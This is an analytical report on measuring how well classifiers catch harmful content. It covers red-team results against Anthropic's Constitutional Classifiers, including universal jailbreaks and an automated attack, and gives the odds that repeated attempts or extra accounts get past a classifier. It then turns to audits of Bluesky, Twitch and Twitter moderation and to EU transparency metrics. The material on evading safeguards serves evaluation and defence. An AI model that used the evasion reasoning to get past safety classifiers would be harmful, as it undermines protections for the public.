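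In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who all work at Anthropic, retested the older two-classifier design with a newer Claude model and a low refusal rate. Human testers made 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions. The testers reported that these four took an average of 27 hours to find.

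The prototype had withstood over 3,000 hours of testing, but it refused 44% of traffic, compared with 0.073% for the retested version. The prototype's stricter threshold probably accounts for part of the difference in robustness, but the classifiers and the questions had also changed, and testers had had time to learn how such systems behave.

Cunningham and colleagues then built three new systems. The first uses an exchange classifier, which reads Claude's answer together with the user's message. The second screens exchanges with a classifier that uses less compute and sends only the suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. In the third, a probe on Claude's internal activations screens exchanges first and also contributes to the final score.

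| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing required and that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%. Compared with the retested version of the older design, the refusal rate fell by about a third.

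The evidence that the final system is harder to beat is weaker than it looks in the table, because the counts are small. At the older design's rates, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. The chance of finding no universal jailbreak would be about one in three. These calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

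The outcome also depends on who does the testing. In the paid programme, no single jailbreak got the two-stage system to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The British government's AI Security Institute has since reported what it believes is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack triggers many flags while searching for jailbreaks, so the institute recommends monitoring large batches of interactions as well as checking each one.

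Safeguards can also have narrower jailbreaks even when testers find no universal one. Anthropic's *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours on the safeguards of its Fable 5 model without finding a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity tasks. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government imposed export controls on the model on June 12 and that Anthropic suspended access for all users until July 1. The news aggregator ThreatCluster, in *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), attributes the controls to a method Amazon researchers found for bypassing the safeguards. It reports that a new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use this method. That rate, if correct, is high for one known attack but doesn't predict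 recall on new ones. Anthropic has also drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could make it easier to compare narrow bypasses with universal ones.

### Repeated attempts

A classifier with high recall per attempt can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If it catches each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of n attempts is

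1 − rⁿ.

With 95% recall and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 99% recall, it is 18%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Twenty slight variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason, in which case the chance of at least one miss stays near 5%, about the same as for a single attempt. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the chance of a miss starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per attempt, the chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts is 96%.

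Banning accounts reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make. If a company bans an account after three flags and its classifier has 95% recall, an attacker has a 14% chance of getting a message past the classifier before the ban. Someone who can open seven accounts gets at least 21 attempts, which raises the chance to 66%. Bans can also affect innocent users. If 0.05% of harmless messages are flagged, a user who sends 6,000 of them will collect three flags on average.

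A company can also review conversations later with slower, stronger classifiers. If this second check catches half of the misses, whatever the attack, the chance that at least one of the 20 attempts gets past both checks is 40%. When the review catches a miss, the attacker already has the answer, but the company can close the account and retrain the classifier.

One miss by the classifier may not enable much harm, because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues model an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a project is only 0.6%. Retrying failed steps would raise that chance, and a universal jailbreak would remove most of the protection, because a strategy that works for one step would probably work for the others.

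### Measuring the cost to an attacker

Adaptive attacks overcame all twelve published defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), although the developers of most had reported strong results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

A classifier can be useful even if some attacks get past it, because it can make an attack take so much effort that most people give up. Anthropic claims this for its own system. Showing it requires a record of attackers' hours, attempts and results, compared with the same figures for a model without a classifier.

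The 27 hours for the older design and the 33 to 50 hours in the public test cover only people who succeeded. All participants in the public test together spent about 3,700 hours to produce one clearly universal jailbreak. The shorter times are a better estimate for a highly skilled attacker, and the total is a better estimate for someone with no reason to expect success. Either figure is a large increase over most unguarded models, for which Anthropic says universal jailbreaks are already widely known.

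Attempts are easier to count, but their number depends on how the testers work. A person may think for an hour before sending one query, while a program sends thousands. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the number of queries per vulnerability rose from 53,000 to 198,000, but this rise is meaningful only if testers used both systems in much the same way.

A jailbreak that evades the classifier may still be of little use if it makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly under normal conditions, but 32% and 49% under two kinds of attack that could evade the older classifiers. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

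All three measures describe how hard it is to find a jailbreak. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can use it with almost no effort until the company fixes it, so the difficulty for them depends mainly on how long the fix takes.

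## Audits of deployed moderation systems

An auditor of a social platform has to search for harmful posts the system missed among a great many harmless ones, whereas people who test a guard model by attacking it already know which of their messages are harmful.

Audits of moderation systems on Bluesky, Twitch and Twitter (now X) reported headline figures of 22%, 22% and 20%, but these measure different things and are similar only by coincidence. Bluesky's figure is the share of harmful posts that its software and human moderators labelled. Twitch's is the share of hateful test messages that a filter blocked. Twitter's is the share of hateful tweets that the company or the users who posted them had removed within five months.

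### How many posts an auditor has to read

The simplest method is to draw posts at random, have people judge them, and calculate what share of the harmful ones the system flagged. If the sample contains n harmful posts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / n).

To estimate a recall near 50% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, an auditor needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385, harmful posts. If one post in 1,000 is harmful, the auditor has to read about 385,000 posts to find that many. At 100 posts an hour, this would take one person 3,850 hours.

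An auditor who knows how many posts the system flagged can do better with two samples, one of flagged posts and one of unflagged posts. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group gives an estimate of the hits and the misses:

estimated recall = (F × p) / (F × p + U × q),

where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, p is the harmful share of the flagged sample (the precision), and q is the harmful share of the unflagged sample.

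Suppose a system flags 2,000 of 1,000,000 posts with 90% precision, and reviewers find 5 harmful posts in a random sample of 5,000 unflagged ones. The system catches 2,000 × 0.9 = 1,800 harmful posts and misses an estimated 998,000 × 5/5,000 = 998. Its estimated recall is 1,800 / 2,798, or about 64%.

That estimate rests on only five harmful posts found in a sample of 5,000. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is 1.6 to 11.7 harmful posts per 5,000, so the system could have missed between about 320 and 2,330 posts, which puts its recall between 44% and 85%. Reading more of the flagged posts would barely narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of missed posts. To reduce the margin of error to five percentage points, reviewers would have to find about 80 missed posts, which means reading about 80,000 unflagged ones. A single random sample would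 need about 126,000 posts for the same precision.

Reviewers' mistakes can affect the recall estimate as much as chance does. If reviewers wrongly judge one harmless post in 1,000 to be harmful, they will record about five misses in the sample of 5,000 even if the system missed nothing, and its recall will appear to be 64% instead of 100%. Checking every supposed miss a second time takes little work and removes much of this error.

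Reviewers can also find more misses by concentrating on the unflagged posts with the highest classifier scores. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by classifier score. Suppose that half of the 998 misses in the example are in the top 3% of unflagged posts, and that reviewers read 2,500 posts from that group and 2,500 from the rest. They would find about 42 harmful posts in the high-scoring group, compared with two or three in a random sample of 2,500 unflagged posts. Each of the 42 represents only 12 posts, so the estimate for that group is fairly accurate.

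But the reviewers would expect to find only one or two harmful posts in the rest, and each of those represents 387 posts. If they found none, they would estimate a recall of 78%, and if they found three, 52%. Oversampling therefore helps most when nearly all the misses have high scores. An auditor who skips the low-scoring posts has to assume they contain no harm, which will be wrong if the classifier doesn't recognise some kind of harm. Ranking the posts with a different classifier reduces this risk, unless both miss the same kind of harm.

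### Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network, publishes the labels its moderation service applies, which makes it unusually easy to audit. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues collected the labels from 2025 and drew two samples: 1,000 posts with a harm label and 1,000 random posts. Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 91% of the 2,000 posts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.802 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Both figures combine the two samples, so they don't show how well the researchers agreed on the random posts, nearly all of which were harmless.

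Annotators judged 83.7% of the labelled Bluesky posts to be harmful, which is the system's precision in this sample. The sample contained about 111 posts for each of nine labels, but the "porn" label, which had 100% precision, accounts for about 70% of the harm labels collected. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky uses it raises the overall precision to about 95%. The "rude" label had the lowest precision, at 51%. Nearly all of the "rude" posts were replies, and the annotators judged them without seeing the rest of the conversation.

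Of the 1,000 random posts, 27 were harmful and the service had labelled 6 of those, a recall of 22.2%. With so few harmful posts, the 95% interval is wide, from about 11% to 41%.

Applying the two-sample formula to Bluesky's public records gives a somewhat narrower estimate. The researchers retrieved about 10.4 million harm labels on posts, and Bluesky (2026) reports that users wrote 1.41 billion posts that year. So about 0.74% of posts had a label, and at 95% precision about 0.70% had a correct one. In the random sample, 21 of the 994 unlabelled posts were harmful, or 2.1%. Recall is then 0.70 / (0.70 + 2.1), or about 25%, with an interval of 18% to 35%. This calculation is rough because a post can have several labels and about a third of the labels were on posts that the researchers couldn't retrieve. Including all of those labels would raise the estimate to about 34%.

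The low recall comes mostly from harms that Bluesky leaves to human moderators. Its software labels sexual and graphic images, typically within seconds, while moderators handle rudeness, intolerance and threats. The median "rude" label arrived 8.4 days after the post. In the random sample, the service caught six of the ten posts (60%) with harms the software covers, and none of the 17 with harms moderators cover. Moderators mostly see what users report, so a rude post that nobody reports will probably stay unlabelled. The 60% is a better estimate of the software's recall than the overall figure, but with only ten posts the interval is 31% to 83%.

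Bluesky hadn't claimed that software would find the other 17. Its *2025 Transparency Report Overview* explains that trained people make the decisions that require context. For images and video, Bluesky claims an "exceptionally high accuracy rate" for its automation and gives a hypothetical case in which 1% of detections are wrong. The audit doesn't contradict this, because accuracy also counts the harmless posts the system correctly leaves alone. In the random sample, the service was right about 979 of 1,000 posts, an accuracy of 97.9%, but its recall was 22%. For the harms that the software covers, accuracy was 99.6% and recall was 60%. The accuracy figures that platforms publish under EU law can also be high when recall is low, for the same reason.

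The annotators used Bluesky's own definitions, so a different written policy doesn't explain the gap. But the definitions are short and broad, and a missing label is often not a serious failure. Bluesky allows consensual adult content and mainly wants people to label it so that others can filter it. Authors can add these labels themselves. In October 2025, Bluesky also began an experiment that put some toxic replies behind an extra click. The audit counted only the service's labels, so Bluesky or the posts' authors may have dealt with some of the apparent misses in other ways.

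Singh and colleagues also looked for harmful posts that Bluesky had missed. For each of 336 labelled posts with a single image, they searched 40 million posts for the most similar unlabelled one. They then ran the similar posts through a reconstruction of Bluesky's software, which combines a commercial image classifier from Hive with fixed rules. For example, one rule applies the self-harm label if Hive's self-harm score is at least 0.96. The reconstruction left 289 of the similar posts unlabelled, and the annotators judged 36 of those to be harmful.

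In 22 of the 36 cases, a relevant score was at least 0.55 but below the threshold. In the other 14, Hive gave high scores only to categories that Bluesky's rules don't use, such as "cleavage". Lower thresholds would catch some of the 22, but the researchers didn't measure how many false alarms this would add.

Of the 336 similar-looking posts this search turned up, 36 (10.7%) were misses, about five times the rate found by reading random posts. This figure doesn't set any limit on recall, because it is a share of similar-looking posts rather than of harmful posts, although the researchers describe it as a lower bound on the recall that the software loses.

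### Twitch

Streamers on the live-streaming site Twitch can turn on AutoMod, a tool that holds viewers' suspicious chat messages for a person to review. Over 80% of channels use it, according to Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven*.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, set up streams that only they could see and turned on AutoMod's four filters for discrimination and slurs at the strictest level. They then used automated accounts to send over 107,000 messages from four public datasets and recorded which ones got through.

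| Dataset | Content | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written hate, mostly without slurs | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real tweets with indirect hate | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

The highest recall in the table is AutoMod's 41% on DynaHate, but AutoMod also blocked 41% of the harmless messages in that dataset, so it couldn't tell hateful messages from harmless ones. The overall recall of 22% depends on how many messages came from each dataset, and weighting the four equally would lower it to 18%.

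No human moderators took part, so this audit isolates the software better than the Bluesky audit does. But it tests AutoMod on known datasets rather than on messages from Twitch users, and recall could differ greatly between the two because AutoMod relies heavily on slurs. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive, slur-free messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs for those groups. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Its recall on real chat therefore probably depends on how often hateful users type slurs, and it could be far above 22% if most of them do.

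A stricter AutoMod setting would catch little more indirect hate. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, recall was 5.3% at the most lenient active level and 6.4% at the strictest.

The definition of harm probably explains some of the misses on SBIC, where AutoMod caught 19% of the posts that every annotator had called offensive. Shukla and colleagues describe these posts as hateful, but Twitch's rule on hate covers only attacks connected with protected characteristics such as race, religion or disability. The researchers also left AutoMod's filters for profanity, sexual content and hostility switched off, which might have caught some of the other offensive posts. This explanation is weaker for the remaining datasets, whose creators set out to collect hate speech. When Shukla and colleagues gave several general language models Twitch's guidelines and a sample of 10,000 of the messages, the models did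 better than AutoMod.

Twitch's guidelines forbid hateful conduct, but that rule doesn't specify how much of it AutoMod detects. The guidelines also allow sensitive words in an empowering context, but AutoMod blocked 98.5% of a set of educational or supportive messages containing such words at its strictest level, and 89.5% at a medium level. GPT-4o wrote these messages around only 20 phrases, so the percentages may not apply to supportive messages in general.

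AutoMod is also only one layer of Twitch's moderation. Some messages with slurs never reached it, apparently because Twitch had blocked them earlier. Twitch also kept banning the auditors' accounts, so they had to create about 30. The auditors suspect that anti-fraud measures caused the bans, but someone who posted hate on this scale would presumably face the same bans, as well as human moderators in many channels.

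### Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues started with all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, about a month before Twitter changed owners. They drew 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They also sampled tweets by country and by popularity, for a total of 540,000 annotated tweets. Three native speakers judged each tweet under Twitter's hate policy, and the lead researcher rechecked every tweet that any of them had called hateful. Of the 240,000 random tweets, 706 were hateful, an average prevalence of 0.29%.

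Five months later, 144 of the 706 hateful tweets were gone, or 20.4%, with a confidence interval of about 18% to 24%. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Another 11.8% were deleted individually, and the data don't show whether Twitter or the author deleted them. Twitter itself therefore removed somewhere between 8.6% and 20.4%.

Even the lower figure may overstate how much Twitter acted against hate, because most of the hateful tweets that disappeared probably did so for other reasons. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted a hateful tweet in the sample and 8.2% of those who didn't. After adjustment for language and some other features of the tweets, hateful tweets disappeared 2.6 percentage points more often than other tweets, with an interval of −0.4 to 5.6 points. In a similar comparison, the difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult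 content.

These figures don't measure the recall of Twitter's classifiers, because the software may have flagged many of the tweets that stayed up, and moderators may have overruled the flags or never reviewed them. The researchers also collected tweets about ten minutes after posting, so the sample excludes anything Twitter blocked sooner. However, they searched tweets less than ten minutes old for severe hate speech and found explicit violations still online, so large-scale instant removal is unlikely.

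Twitter's policy also allowed the company to reduce a tweet's reach without removing it. The researchers found no sign that violent hateful tweets got less engagement than comparable tweets, but they measured engagement after only ten minutes, which may be too early to see the effect.

The annotators applied Twitter's own written policy, so a difference in policy probably doesn't explain the low removal rate. They often disagreed about how to apply it, with a kappa of only 0.50. But the tweets they most confidently called hateful were no more likely to disappear, so borderline cases don't seem to be the main reason either.

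According to Tonneau and colleagues, Twitter's last transparency report before the company was sold presented hate speech as one of the categories Twitter acted on most. This is consistent with the audit, since a count of actions doesn't measure recall.

The researchers also tested whether software alone could do better by running public classifiers and GPT-5.1, a general language model OpenAI released years after the tweets were posted, on the annotated tweets. None achieved both high recall and high precision. Flagging the top 3.2% of tweets by score would catch about half of the hateful ones, but at a prevalence of 0.29%, only about 4.5% of the flagged tweets would be hateful. Many of the highest-scoring false alarms were insults or profanity that didn't target a protected group.

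They then simulated a system in which software ranks the tweets and people decide. Three moderators review each tweet and each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour, so 1,000 moderators working eight hours would review about 267,000 tweets a day. They used the staff numbers that X reported in late 2023 and assumed that 31% of moderators work on hate speech. With that many people, review would prevent an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages.

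Preventing 80% of hate in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of the company's annual revenue, or about $400 million. Doing so only in English would cost 1.3% of revenue, and only in German about $21 million. Both costs are well below the maximum fines under the British and German laws that the researchers considered. They conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits.

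The cost estimate is much less certain than the removal rate. The 80% refers to engagement, and the simulation sends popular tweets to moderators first, so the share of hateful tweets caught could be much lower. The simulation also uses engagement from the first ten minutes both to choose the tweets and measure the benefit, but real moderators could prevent only the engagement that comes after their decision. And it assumes that moderators will recognise the hateful tweets they see, although the study's annotators agreed only moderately. On the other hand, three moderators per tweet is probably more than a platform would use. With one, the cost would fall by two thirds, but nobody would catch that moderator's mistakes.

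## Platforms' published accuracy figures and what their records can prove

The auditors of Bluesky and Twitter had to find the missed posts themselves. A platform is better placed to do this because it holds every post, along with the flags, user reports and appeals. Yet Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech, which it publicised for years, leaves out missed posts.

### Facebook's 97% and its internal estimates

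According to Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020), the company found 23.6% of the hate speech it removed in the last quarter of 2017 before any user reported it. Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, gave a rate of over 97% in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021).

That same year, former product manager Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* includes an internal estimate that Facebook was deleting less than 5% of all hate speech posted, which the internal document describes as optimistic. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* prints a longer excerpt, which puts earlier, more rigorous estimates closer to 3%.

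Both figures can be true because they are shares of different totals. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 400 of them. Its software found 388 of those 400 before any user reported them. The proactive rate is 388/400, or 97%, but Facebook has removed only 4% of the hateful posts.

The proactive rate can rise when a platform removes fewer hateful posts. If user reports had led to 112 removals instead of 12, Facebook would have removed 500 posts and its proactive rate would have been 77.6%. If Facebook then made it harder to complain, and removals from user reports fell back to 12, the rate would rise to 97% while 100 more hateful posts stayed up. Something like this may have happened at Facebook. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Facebook cut the time reviewers spent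 on hate speech complaints in 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to the documents the Journal reviewed, these changes inflated the software's apparent success in the public statistics.

The proactive rate is also easy to misread. Kissane found that several news outlets, including Ars Technica and Fast Company, presented a proactive rate of about 95% as the share of all hate speech that Facebook caught.

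The leaked estimates are also hard to interpret because accounts of them use different units. In the excerpts CBS News published, 2% and 5% are shares of the hate speech on the platform. Fox Business describes shares of views. A senior engineer estimated in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts that generated 2% of hate speech views, and another team put this at 3% to 5% in March 2021. The share of posts removed could be quite different if a few posts attract most of the views.

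Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded in a Bloomberg article, republished by Daily Maverick, that the estimate counted automatic removals but not posts that Facebook had removed after human review or demoted. The company declined to say what share it demoted. If Stone was right, Facebook acted on more than 5% of hate speech, but nobody outside the company can tell how much more.

The low figure also reflects the choice of threshold. An internal memo quoted by Kissane describes training a classifier and letting it delete posts automatically at 95% precision, which its author thought was "just never going to make much of a dent". Rosen defended the high threshold, because a lower one would remove more posts by people describing or condemning hate speech. When the software was less certain, it could show a post to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. So a recall of 3% to 5% for automatic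 deletion doesn't mean the classifier gave the rest low scores. But the engineer who wrote the 2019 note doubted that Facebook could get beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy.

Rosen acknowledged that "our proactive rate doesn't tell us what we are missing" and asked people to judge the company by prevalence instead. Facebook estimated that hate speech made up 0.05% of content views, or five in every 10,000, down by almost half in three quarters. Prevalence counts what the system missed, and it is a better measure for users who want to know how often they will come across hate speech. But it doesn't measure recall, because it would be 0.05% whether Facebook had prevented 5% of about 5.3 potential hate speech views per 10,000 or 95% of 100.

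### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by official EU language.

In 2024, the European Commission added a standard template for transparency reports through Implementing Regulation 2024/2835. Its central requirement, quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), is "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". Platforms must also describe how they calculated the figures. The first reports to use the template covered the second half of 2025 and were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports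 under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The largest platforms must report twice a year.

The phrase "recall for automatically removed content" is a problem because calculating recall requires counting the harmful content a classifier missed, and removed content includes none of it. A platform that reports recall therefore has to decide what other content to check for misses.

That decision can determine the result. Suppose software removes 900 harmful posts, moderators remove another 100, and 4,000 stay up unnoticed. The software's recall is 100% (900/900) if measured on its own removals, 90% (900/1,000) if measured on everything the platform removed, and 18% (900/5,000) if measured on all harmful posts, which requires a sample of what is still online. Only the 18% is recall in the ordinary sense, but a platform could plausibly enter any of these figures in the template.

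### The first harmonised figures

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the reports of the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Their table lists each platform's own figures without the method behind them. Readers can still infer some of the method, because accuracy, precision and recall together imply how much of the tested content was harmful.

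The errors in a test are the misses plus the false alarms. As shares of all items, the misses are harmful share × (1 − recall), and the false alarms are harmful share × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Together they equal 1 − accuracy, so

harmful share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision).

The last column below gives the result of this formula for the published figures, assuming that each platform calculated all three from the same items and used the standard definitions.

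| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share of tested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
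| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The implied shares are rough, especially where a platform seems to have rounded its figures to whole percentages, but the differences are far too large for rounding to explain. Pinterest, TikTok and X report recall above 90%, and their figures fit a test in which about three-quarters or more of the items broke the rules. Far fewer ordinary posts do. In the audit of Twitter, 0.29% of random tweets were hateful.

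These three platforms may therefore have measured recall on posts that software or users had already flagged, so harmful posts that neither had flagged would not count as misses. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have the lowest recall for user content, and their figures are consistent with tests in which at most 2% of items were harmful, which is much closer to real traffic. The table does not show that X catches nearly twice as large a share of harmful posts as Facebook.

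Snapchat's figures are inconsistent. If precision is 94% and recall is 95% on the same items, accuracy must be at least about 89%, but Snapchat reports 84%. It may have used different samples for the three measures, averaged them over countries, or defined accuracy differently.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% means its software caught about one harmful item in 670. Its accuracy was still 98.9%, because nearly all the items were harmless. YouTube may be counting only removals in which no person took part, much as Facebook did in its leaked estimate. In that case, the recall figure would be weak evidence of how often YouTube's classifiers detect a harmful video and pass it to a moderator.

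YouTube reports a recall of 99.96% for advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues say the contrast with user content raises questions about how to interpret and compare the figures, but they don't identify a cause. The figures imply that 59% of the advertisements and 1% of the user content were harmful, which suggests that YouTube tested very different kinds of sample. YouTube may also be much better at detecting harmful advertisements than harmful user content, but these figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

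Many of the required breakdowns by language are missing. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues say in one passage that LinkedIn gave figures for 22 languages, but in another that it reported by country. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of its content.

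Country is a poor substitute for language, since people in one country post in several languages. The missing breakdowns matter because performance can vary widely. According to one of the leaked Facebook documents, the company acted on 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan, far below even the low global estimates.

### Davy's criticism and the companies' reply

The DSA mostly requires counts of removals, notices and appeals. Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist at the design company Canva, argues that regulators instead need evaluation metrics, which depend on people judging whether the system's decisions were right. Recall, precision and prevalence are his main examples. He traces the law's choice of counts to a 2020 consultation in which the Commission asked companies what they already published voluntarily. The answer options closely resembled the counts the law now requires.

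Industry's main objection to publishing precision and recall is that many posts are ambiguous. In 2019, an independent expert panel commissioned by Facebook recommended that the company publish both measures for its software and its human reviewers. According to Davy, Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally.

In the audit of Twitter, trained native speakers often disagreed about which tweets were hateful. This ambiguity makes recall harder to measure, but platforms can account for it by publishing a range. Suppose software catches 60 of 100 clear violations and 10 of 50 borderline ones. Recall is 60% if the borderline posts don't count as harmful and 47% if they do, and a regulator would learn far more from either figure than from a count of removals. Facebook's objection is also hard to reconcile with its use of prevalence,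 because someone has to decide which of the viewed posts are hate speech before the company can calculate prevalence.

Davy's claim that the implementing regulation dealt with the format of the reports and did not address the definitions of the metrics is only partly right, because the template names precision and recall and requires platforms to explain their methods. But it doesn't specify what data platforms should use to calculate the figures, and it covers only automated removals, so a platform can comply without evaluating its human moderators or estimating how much harmful content users see. When the Commission announced the first harmonised reports, it gave the volume of moderation decisions as its example of what people could now easily compare.

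Agarwal and colleagues describe three ways in which a platform could meet the requirement for an accuracy indicator. It could have people re-check a sample of its decisions, which costs money but produces independent evidence. It could describe its accuracy in words, which gives outsiders nothing to test. Or it could define accuracy as the share of decisions that it did not reverse on appeal. This last option is nearly free because the records already exist, but a platform could raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

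Appeals also don't help measure recall, because users appeal against removals. The Commission has reported that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. Those reversals are evidence of many wrong decisions to act but give no information about harmful posts that nobody acted on.

Davy sees other ways to get better figures for the largest platforms. These platforms must publish annual assessments of the risks they create and undergo independent audits, and regulators could expect them to back claims about effective moderation with recall and precision. The DSA also lets approved researchers request internal data.

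### A ceiling on recall from a platform's own records

Users find some of the misses. When someone reports a post that the software left up and the platform removes it for breaking the rules, the platform has confirmed a miss. Agarwal and colleagues, all three at Meta, show how to turn these confirmed misses into an upper limit on recall.

Let T be the number of correct removals and C the number of confirmed misses. Every confirmed miss is a real miss, so the total number of misses is at least C. Therefore

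recall = T / (T + all misses) ≤ T / (T + C).

In their worked case, a platform has made 1,000,000 removals and confirmed 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. If the platform also reversed 47,000 of the removals on appeal, the number of correct removals, T, is at most 953,000 and the ceiling falls to 87.2%. In both cases, recall is below a 95% target.

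The people who report posts are not a representative group, and many harmful posts go unreported. User reports therefore can't give a reliable estimate of recall, but they can still set a ceiling on it, because unreported misses only lower true recall. If users reported just one miss in ten, the platform in the example would have missed 1,400,000 posts and its recall would be about 42%, while the ceiling would still be 87.7%.

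Facebook's proactive rate is also, at best, an upper limit on the recall of its software. The rate is T / (T + C), where T is the number of posts that the software found and C is the number removed after user reports. It omits harmful posts in neither group, so Facebook's 97% is compatible with a true recall of 4%.

The ceiling holds only under several conditions. The hardest to meet is that T must include every correct removal of harmful content in the area under study, however it was made. Platforms also remove posts when they suspend accounts, clear out old material or comply with legal orders. If such measures had correctly removed another 1,000,000 posts in the worked case, the true ceiling would be 2,000,000 / 2,140,000, or 93.5%, not 87.7%.

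T must also be an upper limit on the number of correct removals, not a best guess. Suppose a platform made 100 removals, all correct, and has confirmed five misses. Its recall can then be at most 100/105, or 95.2%. If an audit sample happens to put precision at 95%, someone who uses T = 95 will calculate a ceiling of 95/100, or 95%, which could be below the platform's true recall.

The confirmed misses must also be genuine, meaning that the platform removed each post under the same policy, on the same evidence and by the same standard that applied when the software let it pass. A post removed because the rules changed doesn't count, and neither do repeated reports of the same post. In the worked case, the conclusion that the platform fell short of 95% would still hold if up to about 62% of the confirmed misses were not genuine.

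Finally, the removals and the misses must cover the same type of harm, language, market and period. Published records don't always allow this. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, added up the categories of removal in Instagram's first four DSA reports and never reached the stated total. The gap was 71.4 million removals in the first report and about 148,000 in the fourth. The totals include "other violations", which may account for the gap, but a reader can't assign those removals to any type of harm. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, excluding advertisements, while the EU's public database of moderation decisions contained 170,000.

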